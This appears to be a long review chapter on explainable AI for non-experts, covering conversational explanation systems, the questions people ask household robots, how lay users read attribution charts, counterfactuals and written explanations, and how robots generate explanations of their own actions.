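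## Does it help to let people question the machine?

A single explanation can only answer the question its designer expected. The refused loan applicant who wanted to know something else has to work it out herself. If she can question the machine, she can ask for what is missing and object when an answer looks wrong. People usually explain things to one another this way, so many researchers expect a dialogue to work better than any single explanation.

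### From a question to an answer

Suppose the lender's website lets the applicant type "Why did you refuse me?" The program behind it has to do five things:

1. Classify the question. She might be asking why something happened, why something else did not, what would happen if an input changed, or how the program works in general. She wrote "why", but she probably means "why not approve me?"
2. Identify the contrast case. Here it is approval, the only other possible result.
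3. Compute an explanation. A search for a counterfactual finds that a loan of 2 would raise her score from 8 to 12.
4. Put the explanation into words. The website replies, "You scored 8 and needed 12. A loan of £2,000 would have passed."
5. Handle a follow-up or a challenge. She types "What about 3,000?" without mentioning her job, so the program has to carry over her two years from before. It reruns the model and reports a score of 10. She then objects that she has been in her job for three years. The program cannot check this, but it can work out that three years and the original loan would give 11, which is still too low.

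She now has three scores. Borrowing a thousand less adds 2 points and another year in the job adds 3, so if she guesses that the rule is a weighted sum, she can work out the whole rule. She could then predict the lender's decisions about other people, which she couldn't do from the attribution or the counterfactual alone.

Formal dialogue models set out which moves each side may make and in what order. *A dialogue system specification for explanation* (Walton, 2011) describes a model with an opening stage, an explanation stage and a closing stage. In this model, an explanation succeeds only if it transfers understanding, which the parties test by switching to an examination dialogue. The lender's website could test the applicant's understanding by asking them to predict the result for someone with four years in a job and a loan of 5.

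Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, built their model from 398 explanation dialogues from sources such as journalists' interviews, chatbot conversations and Supreme Court transcripts. They labelled each passage by type, such as question, explanation, acknowledgement or argument, and derived the permitted sequences from these labels. After a question, the explainer either answers or asks for clarification. The listener can then acknowledge the answer, ask a follow-up, or start an argument, which the two sides settle before returning to the explanation. The applicant's "What about 3,000?" is a follow-up, and her correction about the three years starts an argument. Unlike Walton's model, theirs has no examination stage.

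In a test of the model, 14 people played the board game Ticket to Ride on a computer, with an agent that predicted their opponent's routes partly from the opponent's eye movements. A hidden person wrote the agent's messages. Of the 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the model. In the other five, people made overlapping moves, such as starting an argument before the agent had answered their last question. The hidden writer was following the model, so only the players could depart from it, which makes the result weaker support than it may seem. The study also did not measure whether the players understood the agent better.

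*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a working system that handles all five steps for models that use tables of data. The system, TalkToModel, uses a language model to translate each question into commands in a small programming language. In one example, a user asks what a diabetes model predicts for patients over 30, and what it would predict if their body mass index rose by 10. The commands select the patients, change the index and run the model, which predicts diabetes for 53.2 per cent of them before the change and 69.9 per cent after it. The user can then ask how important the index is "on the over thirty group". When a question doesn't specify a group, other commands can retrieve one selected earlier in the conversation.

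TalkToModel puts its results into prewritten sentences, so the language model cannot invent a reason. But the model can still turn a question into the wrong commands, and the user may then get a true answer to a different question. On questions that crowd workers had reworded, the best version produced exactly the right commands 64 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset. When the question needed a combination of commands that was not in the training examples, it did so 24 to 51 per cent of the time.

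If the question calls for a feature attribution, the system computes several with LIME and SHAP and picks the one that scores best on a test of faithfulness. The test adds random noise to the inputs that an attribution ranks highest and measures how far the model's output moves:

Fudge(f, x, m) = (1/N) × Σ | f(x) − f(x + εₙ ⊙ m) |

Here x is the case, f(x) is the model's output, εₙ is the nth of N samples of noise, and m selects the top-ranked inputs, so that only they receive the noise. The program repeats this for the top input, the top two and so on, up to half the inputs, and adds up the results. A good ranking gives a high total, because adding noise to the inputs that matter most should change the output most. But the test checks only the ranking, not the size or direction of each input's contribution. The best of several candidates may also still be poor.

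### What people ask

Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, collected 1,893 questions for household robots from 100 people. Each participant watched four or five short videos of robots doing chores and read two written reports of a robot's day. After each one they wrote four questions, two about what they had just seen or read and two about what such a robot should be able to answer more generally. The researchers sorted the questions into 12 categories, including these six:

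| What the question is about | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Details of what the robot did | 21.4% | "What temperature did you cook the food at?" |
| What the robot can do | 12.6% | "Can you do that faster?" |
| How well the task went | 10.7% | "Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat?" |
| Why the robot did something | 9.8% | "Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?" |
| The state of the home | 8.1% | "Was the cat afraid of you?" |
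| Possible problems | 6.1% | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" |

Most research on explainable robots concentrates on why-questions, but these made up less than a tenth of all the questions. Only 28 per cent of the why-questions named an alternative, so a robot would usually have to infer which alternative the person had in mind.

Participants also rated how important it was that a robot could answer each of their questions, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings differed only modestly between categories. Questions about possible problems scored highest, at 4.01, and questions about the robot's beliefs, feelings and opinions scored lowest, at 3.53. Why-questions were second lowest, at 3.58.

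People with little experience of robots asked more about simple facts. Details of the robot's actions made up 23.3 per cent of their questions, compared with 15.7 per cent for more experienced people, and the state of the home made up 9.8 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent. Experienced people asked more about possible problems and how the robot made decisions. The experienced group had only 24 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

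People's questions also depended on what they had already seen. Questions about the details of the robot's actions made up 36 per cent of questions after a written report but only 16 per cent after a video, which showed many of those details. The robots in the study made few mistakes. People might ask why-questions more often, and consider them more important, when a robot has just done something strange.

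These results affect what a robot needs to record. It cannot truthfully answer "Did you power off the washing machine?" without a log of its actions, and Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model without such a log may make up an answer. Classifying the questions is also hard. A second person sorted 96 of them and agreed with the first on 79 per cent. For example, "Are you able to tell me if we're low on forks" could be asking about the robot's abilities or about how many forks are left.

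### Fitting the answer to the person

People often question a robot's action because they expected a different one. In *Finding Uncommon Ground*, Spillner, Zargham and colleagues propose that the robot should use what it knows about the person to work out why they were surprised. In their example, a robot has helped bake a birthday cake that must stay cool until the evening. The cake is too big for the fridge, so the robot puts it on the patio table. The robot's owner asks, "Why did you put the cake outside?"

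"Because it has to stay cool" is true, but she already knows that. She may not know that the cake is too big for the fridge, or that the patio is cooler than the house today. Or she may know both and want to correct the robot because she thinks a patio is no place for a cake. To choose between these possibilities, the robot keeps a record of the situation, its general rules, the user and their earlier conversations. If the record suggests that she already knows or accepts something, the robot treats that as a less likely source of her surprise. The proposal is for robots that reason with explicit facts and rules, so applying it to a system that has learned from examples would take further work.

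Another approach is to let users adapt the explanation. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) describes a system in which people can set conditions on a counterfactual. For example, an applicant who needs the full £4,000 could tell the program to keep the loan amount fixed, and it would show that three years and four months in her job would be enough. Sokol and Flach distinguish such interactive explanations from an interactive interface that only lets users switch between ready-made charts. Asking users what they want also means the designer doesn't have to model their beliefs in advance.

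Some users are confused but don't ask anything. In *Utilising Explanations to Mitigate Robot Conversational Failures*, Kontogiorgos (2023) argues that a robot should look for signs of confusion in people's faces, gaze and movements, and not always wait for them to ask why. The explanation can also be nonverbal. In an invented example, a robot assisting a goldsmith reaches twice for a tool that is too close for it to grasp, and the goldsmith sees the problem and hands it the tool. Kontogiorgos describes such explanations as constructed by both parties, drawing on work by Katharina Rohlfing and colleagues, who treat explanation as a social practice.

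However, Doğan, Markelius and Gunes (2026) warn in *Designing Social Robots with Ethical, User-Adaptive Explainability* that a robot built on a large language model may misinterpret a neurodivergent person's gaze or tone of voice. It might then move away and say, "I am giving you space because you seemed uncomfortable." This explanation sounds considerate but repeats the misreading. Doğan and her colleagues regard how a robot should make clear what it has adapted and why as an unsolved problem.

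### Do people understand more after asking?

The best evidence for dialogue comes from *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed 60 people who had never worked on explainable AI an image classifier's decision, together with one of four kinds of feature attribution. Twenty people discussed it with a chatbot the researchers had trained for the purpose, twenty with a standard model, and twenty reread the material for 15 minutes. Before and after, participants saw images on which three classifiers gave identical answers, and had to pick the most accurate classifier from the explanations alone.

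Averaged over the four kinds of attribution, scores rose from 46 to 67 per cent with the trained chatbot, from 46 to 54 with the standard one, and from 45 to 47 with rereading. Perceived understanding, on a seven-point scale, rose from 3.9 to 5.2 with the trained chatbot and from 3.9 to 4.7 with the standard one, but hardly changed with rereading. Each of these three conditions had only five participants per kind of attribution. The researchers also chose images for which the better classifiers had more sensible explanations, so the test did not measure whether people could recognise a misleading explanation.

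Participants asked the two chatbots 358 questions. Nearly half were about the explanation in front of them, such as what the colours in a SHAP picture meant, and another quarter were about basic terms. The conversations therefore helped partly by clarifying the explanations. Clearer written instructions might do the same, and a smaller experiment supports this. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026; XAI means explainable AI) compared a group using a chatbot with a group using a fixed set of questions and answers. The chatbot group answered 50 per cent of questions about the model correctly and the other group 47 per cent, a difference well within chance. With about 40 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

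*ReLay* (2026) tested a similar idea with plain-language summaries rather than explanations of a machine. Fifty people read a fixed summary by an expert and another that a language model wrote in response to their questions. Comprehension scores averaged 9.83 with the personalised summary and 9.03 with the fixed one, but 13 people did worse with the personalised summary. The two summaries also had different writers, so the questions may not account for the whole gain.

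TalkToModel worked well for finding information. Slack and colleagues asked 45 healthcare workers, nearly all without training in machine learning, to answer ten questions about the diabetes model, five with TalkToModel and five with a dashboard of charts and menus. They attempted 86 per cent of the questions with TalkToModel and got 92 per cent of those right. With the dashboard, they attempted 75 per cent and got 66 per cent of those right. Many of the questions could be answered with a fact that either system supplied, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient. Participants had the system in front of them as they answered, so the results show how easily they could look things up, not whether they could predict the model's behaviour afterwards.

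*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 306 people, which looked at what people do with the answers. Participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from a system that was right 70 per cent of the time. One group received only the advice. The other groups could also explore explanations through a dashboard, a chat with fixed menus, a similar chat that drew attention to the factors behind their first decision, or a chat with a language model.

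| Explanations | Average minutes | Final accuracy | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 62% | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Dashboard | 34 | 65% | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Menu chat | 52 | 67% | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Menu chat about the user's own factors | 45 | 64% | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Language-model chat | 62 | 63% | 0.48 | 0.11 |

People accepted correct advice more often with the menu chat than with no explanations, but every kind of explanation made them worse at resisting wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, those who chatted with the language model kept a correct first answer 11 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for those who saw no explanations. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group was less accurate than the system alone.

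According to the paper's abstract, the chat improved understanding more than the dashboard did, but the difference was not statistically significant. To test understanding, He and colleagues compared the three factors people named as most important to their decisions with SHAP's ranking. The language-model group did worse than the other groups with explanations. The test is imperfect, since someone who understood the model could still have good reasons to weigh the factors differently.

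### What questioning costs

In that study, people with the language-model chat took nearly three times as long as people without explanations, and were no more accurate. But a chat can save time for someone who needs a particular fact. In the TalkToModel study, the median time per question was 76 seconds with the chat and 159 with the dashboard. *SimXAI* (2026) measured the effort directly as 30 lay users questioned two chat systems about a diabetes model. It counted the turns they needed for each correct answer and the questions they had to repeat or rephrase.

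More control can also mean more effort for users. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), 24 people tried interactive explanations for image classifiers. The controls helped them find relevant information faster, but some controls were overwhelming, and the paper recommends good default views and limits on what users can adjust. People may still prefer interactive formats. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), participants rated them above plain text for understanding and for finding errors, though these ratings measure only perceived benefits.

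Users also have to judge whether the answers are true. Three people checked a sample of the answers in Zhang and colleagues' experiment and judged that about 17 per cent of the trained chatbot's answers and 28 per cent of the standard one's were wrong. Average trust in the explanations rose in both groups.

True answers can create a different problem for the company that owns the model. Sokol and Flach warn that people could use an interactive explainer to copy the model, extract sensitive training data or learn how to game its decisions. The applicant worked out the invented lender's rule from only three scores, though a real model would usually take many more.

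Finally, a dialogue does little for users who never ask questions. The experiments provide little evidence about these users, because most required participants to take part in the dialogue. In the study by He and colleagues, people could not continue until they had seen at least two kinds of explanation, and Wachowiak and colleagues asked participants for four questions each time. People may also be reluctant to challenge a machine. Arguments were common in most of the conversations between people that Madumal and colleagues studied, but rare in the chatbot transcripts.

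Someone who has misunderstood an explanation may see no reason to ask about it. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) therefore uses a chatbot to correct people who conclude more than an explanation supports. But prompting people to think again may not help. The chat that directed people to the factors behind their own decisions did not significantly improve trust or appropriate reliance compared with the ordinary menu chat.

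## Which explanations of AI decisions do non-experts understand best?

People who never question a machine get only the explanation its designer chose. A refused loan applicant, for example, could receive a bar chart of feature attributions, the same figures in sentences, a counterfactual, or the records of three similar customers. Lay people often say they understand plain text explanations better, but researchers who test their understanding have found no clearly best format.

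The evidence comes from separate experiments with different tasks, so it is hard to rank the types of explanation overall. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* found no study of general users that compared attributions, counterfactuals and rules.

### Misreading a chart

An attribution chart has one bar for each input, with longer bars for larger contributions. Even people with technical training misread such charts in Jalali and colleagues' experiment on apartment prices. The researchers gave LIME charts to 24 people and SHAP charts to 22. Each person studied the charts for three apartments that the model had classed as low-priced, then answered questions about how the inputs affected the model's decisions on two more. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 1.

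Total scores averaged 13.7 with SHAP and 11.4 with LIME, a difference that could be due to chance. SHAP users had more difficulty near the border between two price classes, averaging 8.18 for the apartment that the model had classed confidently and 5.55 for the borderline one. LIME users did about equally well on both.

The invented lender shows how a borderline case can be confusing. The applicant's neighbour, who had four years in his job and asked for a loan of 5, scored 12 and only just passed. He scored 7 less than the average applicant, who scores 19, with his employment contributing −3 and his loan −4. Both bars on his chart would point towards refusal, even though the program approved him. The chart leaves out the threshold, the information a borderline applicant needs most.

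Participants also misread the SHAP charts because the software scaled each one separately. An input could have a long bar even when all the contributions were small, and participants took these bars for strong influences. LIME confused people by giving different ranges for the same input. For example, it attributed one apartment's low price partly to F1 being between 0.26 and 0.36, and another's partly to F1 being below 0.26.

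People did not always notice their own mistakes. When Jalali and colleagues asked 20 participants which of the two apartments had been harder, 15 chose the first, but none of those 15 answered the questions about the second correctly. One of them said that by the second apartment it was clear how to use the charts.

The researchers then asked everyone to predict the model's output for apartments it had misclassified. At first, only 11 of the 46 participants worked out both the true price class and the model's wrong answer. After they saw more charts, for counterfactual and misclassified cases near the border, 27 did. Tested understanding improved, but the test apartments and questions were the same both times, and no group tried again without the extra charts, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The extra cases plausibly still helped, since they showed people where the model's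 answer changes.

### Does plain text help?

A chart and a paragraph usually differ in content as well as format, which makes them hard to compare. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of content and format. Members of the public and medical students read about fictional patients whose cancer risk had been estimated by the QCancer calculator. One patient, a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion and difficulty swallowing, had an estimated risk of 31.9 per cent.

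Some explanations were SHAP charts. Others used a simpler method, Occlusion-1, which resets one input at a time to a healthy patient's value and records how much the risk changes. The Occlusion-1 results appeared either as a chart or as a list of statements, for example that difficulty swallowing had raised the risk by 30.793 per cent relative to no difficulty swallowing.

People reported understanding and trusting the Occlusion-1 explanations more than the SHAP ones. But when Rago and colleagues took format into account, only the written version of Occlusion-1 did better than the SHAP chart, so people seem to have preferred the text rather than the simpler calculation. Nobody saw SHAP values as text, which would have tested this more directly.

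Readers can easily misuse even a clearly written explanation. The six figures for the 65-year-old add up to about 108 percentage points, more than three times her total risk. The symptoms reinforce one another in the calculation, so resetting any one of them removes much of the same risk. Shapley values can be added up without this double counting, but a patient has no reason to suspect that the two kinds of percentages differ in this way.

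Rago and colleagues cite work by Szymanski and others in which lay users preferred visual explanations to written ones but misinterpreted them more often. A designer who followed those users' preferences would have chosen the format they understood less well.

A designer can also combine a chart with text. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven explanation charts, including LIME, SHAP and heat maps, on subjects such as credit risk and faulty circuit boards. Everyone saw each chart once by itself and once with a text, written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, that explained how to read the chart and what it meant in that case. The study measured understanding and trust with one statement each, which people rated from 1 to 5.

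Agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 when the text was present, and trust in the model's prediction rose by 0.26. Perceived understanding increased for all seven charts, most for the circuit-board heat map (0.53) and least for a short biography with the important words highlighted (0.19), which people had already found the easiest. An earlier experiment with 63 people and texts by an older model gave similar results.

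The experiment did not test understanding. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the texts may have helped people understand the charts or may only have created an illusion of understanding by sounding logical. Some of the extra trust may also have come from favourable evidence in the texts rather than from a better grasp of the charts. The researchers instructed the language model to include any relevant accuracy improvements, and the text about circuit boards included the finding that heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent.

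### Four formats for the same diagnosis

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared how different explanation formats affect people's decisions. In the study, 623 people without medical training judged whether moles in 12 photographs were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They judged each photograph with and without advice from an AI system, which was right about 10 of the 12. One group saw only the system's prediction and its confidence. The others also saw a heat map of the important areas, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model.

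| Format | Change in accuracy overall (points) | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. The last two columns are more informative. The more a format raised accuracy when the AI was right, the more it lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, which suggests that the formats differed mainly in how strongly they persuaded people.

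Which format looks best therefore depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with a bare prediction, the written explanation raised people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the written explanation would be better only for an AI that was right more than about 58 per cent of the time. The AI in this experiment was right 83 per cent of the time, while people with its help averaged 75.8 per cent, so they would have done better by always accepting its advice.

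Three dermatologists also rated the quality of the explanations. Text had its clearest advantage over heat maps and similar images when the AI was right but the explanation was poor, so people weren't responding mainly to the explanation's quality. The texts came from GPT-4V, an early language model that could interpret images, and Xu and colleagues note that their instructions to the model may have made it sound confident. More cautious texts might have a different effect. The experiment measured how well people diagnosed moles, which is not the same as how well they understood the AI that was advising them.

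### Are counterfactuals easier?

Counterfactuals should suit lay users because they answer a contrastive question and people use them naturally in everyday thought. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, a study of apps that suggest a diagnosis from a user's symptoms, notes that children begin to think counterfactually at around age two.

Patients seem to like counterfactual explanations. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report, describes a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients considered explanations in clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the patient group reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactuals. Higher satisfaction may be a good reason to offer counterfactuals, but it doesn't show that patients understand them better.

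A counterfactual is also only as clear as the inputs it mentions. "A loan of £2,000 would have passed" takes no technical knowledge to understand. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* gives the example of a system that reports a tumour on a breast scan and explains that it would not have reported one if certain pixels had not been white. This explanation is just as simple in form, but a patient who cannot read scans learns almost nothing from it.

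### Knowing the subject

Explanations that use similar examples need no formula or chart, but lay users still have to know which similarities matter. In the earlier experiments on handwritten digits, everyone could easily read the digits. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, repeated the task with digits that people could not read.

Ford and Keane recruited 96 English speakers in the United States, Britain and Ireland. Each participant judged a network's readings of ordinary digits and of digits in Kannada, a script used in southern India. Before each set, participants saw a typical image of every digit with its label. They then saw each of the network's readings with three similar images from the network's training data. They rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the reading was correct, and how helpful the examples were. Ford and Keane counted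 a 4 or 5 for correctness as accepting the reading and a 1 or 2 as identifying an error.

| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct readings accepted | almost 100% | 90% |
| Errors identified | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of examples for correct readings | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness of examples for errors | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| Seconds spent on correct readings | 11.5 | 13.3 |
| Seconds spent on errors | 15.4 | 15.4 |

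People could compare shapes in either script, but in Kannada they did not know how far a digit can vary before it becomes a different one. Someone who reads ordinary digits knows that a 2 may have a loop at the bottom and still be a 2. To someone without that knowledge, three images that resemble the digit the network misread look like good evidence that it was right. Participants still rated the examples for Kannada errors as fairly helpful, and their trust in the system did not differ significantly between the two scripts.

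Every reading came with examples, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have identified more Kannada errors without them. But it shows that a result from a familiar subject may not carry over to an unfamiliar one. The loan applicant knows her own finances, but not how much successful borrowers usually vary. Three similar customers who failed to repay might convince her that the refusal was sound, even if many others like her had repaid. Ford and Keane suggest telling people about the variation within each class, which for a lender could mean also showing similar customers who repaid.

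Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs. A prediction alone raised the accuracy of the doctors' first choice by about 26 points, and a written explanation raised it by about 18. Lay people gained more from the explanation, but the difference between the doctors' two gains could be due to chance. Wrong advice hardly affected the doctors' accuracy.

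That resilience is less impressive than it sounds because the doctors' first choice was right only 11.5 per cent of the time without the AI, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy by much. A better comparison is with 320 medical students who did the same task. The students were more likely than the doctors to be right only when the AI was right. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's explanation that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's against it, while a non-expert may use the same explanation to form an opinion.

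### AI training and the length of an explanation

In *The Who in XAI* (2024), Ehsan, Passi and colleagues found that people with and without an AI background both placed unwarranted faith in numerical explanations. As Truss and colleagues describe it, both groups also found value in explanations that the designers had not intended. The study examined people's perceptions, so it does not show which group could predict a system better. But because even people with an AI background trusted the numbers too much, a designer cannot take an AI specialist's approval of a numerical explanation as evidence that the explanation is sound.

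Other experiments suggest that experience sometimes matters. In the study by Truss and colleagues, people who seldom used explanation tools gained the most perceived understanding and trust from the added text. However, 59 per cent of participants said they used such tools at least weekly, so if they understood the question, they were an unusual group of lay users. Jalali and colleagues tested technically trained people and found that those with more experience scored higher with SHAP, while those with less experience scored higher with LIME. People who took longer also scored higher with LIME. The groups were small, but the LIME results suggest that confident readers may rush through a chart that needs careful study.

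The length of an explanation affects how much work it takes to read, but counting words or bars is too crude a measure of that work. In a 2018 study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan and colleagues gave people an input, a rationale and an output, and timed them as they checked whether the three were consistent. Some kinds of added complexity slowed people down much more than others.

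The texts that Truss and colleagues added had six parts, and the text about circuit boards was longer than many newspaper paragraphs. Yet people spent only about 5 per cent longer on pages with text, a difference that could be due to chance. The text may have helped them work out the chart faster, or they may have skimmed it and felt reassured that an explanation was there. A few questions about its content would have helped to show which happened.

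People's complaints about length also don't reliably show whether the extra material helps. Eight of the SHAP users in the apartment study said the charts confused them very much, and one complained of "too many bars and numbers". All eight had still scored higher after seeing the additional charts.

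## What do people want to hear from a robot that explains itself?

Robots mostly explain themselves aloud, to someone nearby who may have to move a chair, refill a bin or take over the job. A lender, by contrast, usually explains its decision in writing, which the applicant can study at home. Lay people tend to prefer explanations that mention the robot's goal and give a reason in ordinary words. If the robot is stuck and needs help, they also need to know exactly what stopped it. The explanations people like often include this information, but not always, and many experiments have recorded only whether people liked the explanation.

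### How a robot finds something to say

A program can derive a reason explanation from a robot's plan. The household robot's planner starts from a goal, to get the plates to the kitchen unbroken, and from facts it has registered about the room, such as a gap of 52 centimetres beside the chair. To find out which fact mattered, the program changes one and reruns the planner. If the robot would have driven on through a gap of 60 centimetres, the explanation should mention the gap's width. But if a sensor misread a wider gap as 52 centimetres, "the gap is too narrow" is faithful to the robot's decision but false about the room. The method also fails if something other than the planner stopped the robot, such as a jammed wheel.

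A long plan has too many steps to explain them all. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, pick out the critical ones, where the choice of move makes a large difference. For each move a from a position s, their program computes

ω(s, a) = Σ over s′ of δ(s, a, s′) × ρ(s′)

where δ is the probability that the move leads to position s′ and ρ is, in their example, the expected distance from there to the destination. At one square of the example map, moving east gives 5.667 and moving south gives 9.667. The difference of 4 is above the program's threshold, so the robot explains that it moves east because this leads to the shortest route. It can also give a second reason, that moving east leads to "the most flexible future route", because more choices remain open later on. If the robot plans only for distance, as in this example, the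 second reason is a true statement about the move but had no part in the choice.

Many robots run on a behaviour tree, which divides a task into subgoals and actions and tracks which have failed. In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) put the names of the failed parts into a fixed sentence, such as "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw". This correctly identifies the failed step but not the cause, which might be an empty bin or a blocked camera. They therefore added monitors that check whether the conditions for each action hold, so that the robot can report the one that doesn't. They inserted these monitors by hand, so the robot can name only causes that somebody foresaw.

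Robots that learn by trial and error may have neither a plan nor a tree. Many of them store Q-values instead. A Q-value is the total future reward the robot expects if it takes a certain action now and carries on as well as it can, and the robot normally picks the action with the highest one. Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, describe three ways to replace this number with a probability of success. The robot can keep a record of its moves and calculate what share belonged to successful attempts. It can learn the probability alongside the Q-values. Or it can estimate the probability from the Q-value itself:

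P ≈ ½ × log₁₀(Q / R) + 1

where R is the total reward for finishing the task, and the program cuts off results below 0 or above 1. With R = 1, a Q-value of 0.621 becomes 0.897, and the robot reports an 89.7 per cent chance of reaching the table.

The third method needs no extra memory, but its result can differ from the robot's actual success rate. Learning programs usually give a distant reward less weight than a near one. If each step takes a tenth off the reward's value, a certain success 20 steps away has a Q-value of about 0.12, which the formula turns into 54 per cent. Rewards can also include penalties for things like wasted time, so a robot may choose an action for its speed and then explain it by its chance of success.

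The newest approach is to have a language model write the explanation from the robot's records. Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026), in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, start from an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in the robot's world and the relations between them. In 18 runs, their robot and a worker inspected trays of 12 metal cases for computer drives. They used logical rules to compare each pair of runs. The resulting statements were accurate but averaged 1,789 words at the most detailed level. The language model cut this to 132 words and raised a standard readability score from 48 to 85.

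Olivares-Alarcos and his co-authors checked that the meaning had survived by comparing how often each word appeared in the two texts. The average similarity at this level was 0.79 out of 1. But this measure ignores word order, so it would treat "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" as identical. Even a perfect summary could mislead a lay user, because a plan's "cost" was the number of times the robot had been uncertain about its own inspection. The evaluation relied on scores computed from the texts, so it doesn't show what a worker would understand.

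### Percentages, reasons and purposes

Cruz and colleagues tested whether people prefer probabilities to Q-values. They recruited 228 people online and excluded those who had rushed, leaving 183. Participants saw eight actions by robots, such as moving through rooms towards a table or sorting coloured objects. After each action, the robot answered either "why did you do that?" or "why didn't you do something else?", using either Q-values or probabilities, chosen at random. Participants rated how useful the answer was from 0 to 10. The researchers compared 84 people who knew little or nothing about machine learning with 22 who considered themselves experts.

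| | Q-values | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, "why did you?" | 1.38 | 7.25 |
| Non-experts, "why didn't you?" | 2.50 | 7.88 |
| Experts, "why did you?" | 7.41 | 8.58 |
| Experts, "why didn't you?" | 7.26 | 8.15 |

Non-experts strongly preferred explanations with probabilities to ones with Q-values, which they had no way to interpret. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Miller's slogan that probabilities probably don't matter. The probability sentences also usually mentioned the goal, such as reaching the table, while the Q-value sentences did not, so part of the preference may have come from the goal. A fairer test would include an explanation that gives the goal without a probability, such as "I moved to the right because the table is that way."

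The preference for "why didn't you?" answers, which Cruz and colleagues call counterfactual, is much smaller. These answers gave more information because they compared two actions, but they concerned different actions from the other answers. The significance tests compared each rating with the middle of the scale, not one kind of answer with the other. Participants did not have to predict what the robot would do next, so the ratings measure appeal. *Explainable robotic systems* (2020), an earlier paper on the same probabilities, suggested that a Q-value of 1 might make as much sense to people as 100 per cent. A user who reads Q-values that way will not understand a value of −0.411, which the robot reported in one of the scenarios.

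Chen and her co-authors asked 100 people to rate seven kinds of explanation for routes on a map. People said they understood more when the robot gave a reason for a move, whether the reason was that the route was the shortest or the most flexible. Only the shortest-route reason clearly raised people's trust that the explanation was correct. When the robot described only the critical moves instead of every move, people spent less time on the explanation but said they understood and trusted it less.

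This fits poorly with the rule that explanations should be selective. People were told that the missing moves didn't matter but couldn't see this for themselves, and a longer explanation may simply have looked better supported. According to the paper's summary, contrastive explanations increased understanding, but according to its discussion, the version combining all the features did not do so as expected. The contrast was also rather weak, because the explanations never named the move the robot had rejected.

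When people hear an explanation of what a self-driving car did, they seem to care most about the car's purpose. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, 54 people watched short animations of traffic and explained what one car did. They answered separate questions about its goal, about what had influenced it, and about what changes to the scene would have made it act differently. Another 382 people rated the answers and considered those to the question about its goal significantly better than those about changes to the scene. The more an answer seemed to be about the car's goals, desires or intentions, the better and more trustworthy they found it. The people explaining the car's behavior referred to the mental states of a self-driving car as often as to those of a human driver.

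Answers that gave a purpose were not always rated highly. For a car that stopped at a crossing, an answer about obeying traffic laws and keeping pedestrians safe averaged 4.8 out of 5, while "It just followed the directions" averaged 2.06. An answer that named the pedestrians and the sharp turn as influences on the car scored 4.78. The people who wrote the answers knew the car's destination, but the people who rated them did not, so answers about goals may have been rated well partly because they told the raters something new. The writers had no access to any car's software and were guessing from an animation, so the ratings show which guesses sounded best.

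These results don't really conflict with the preference that Cruz and colleagues found. The counterfactual answers in their study compared two actions by how well each served the robot's goal, while the answers about cars described different circumstances, such as a crossing without pedestrians. The paper on cars also reviews experiments with simpler systems, including a program that judges whether drivers are over the alcohol limit. In those experiments, counterfactuals satisfied people more than causes did and made them better at predicting a system's decisions. A person might therefore like explanations that give a purpose best and still learn more from a counterfactual.

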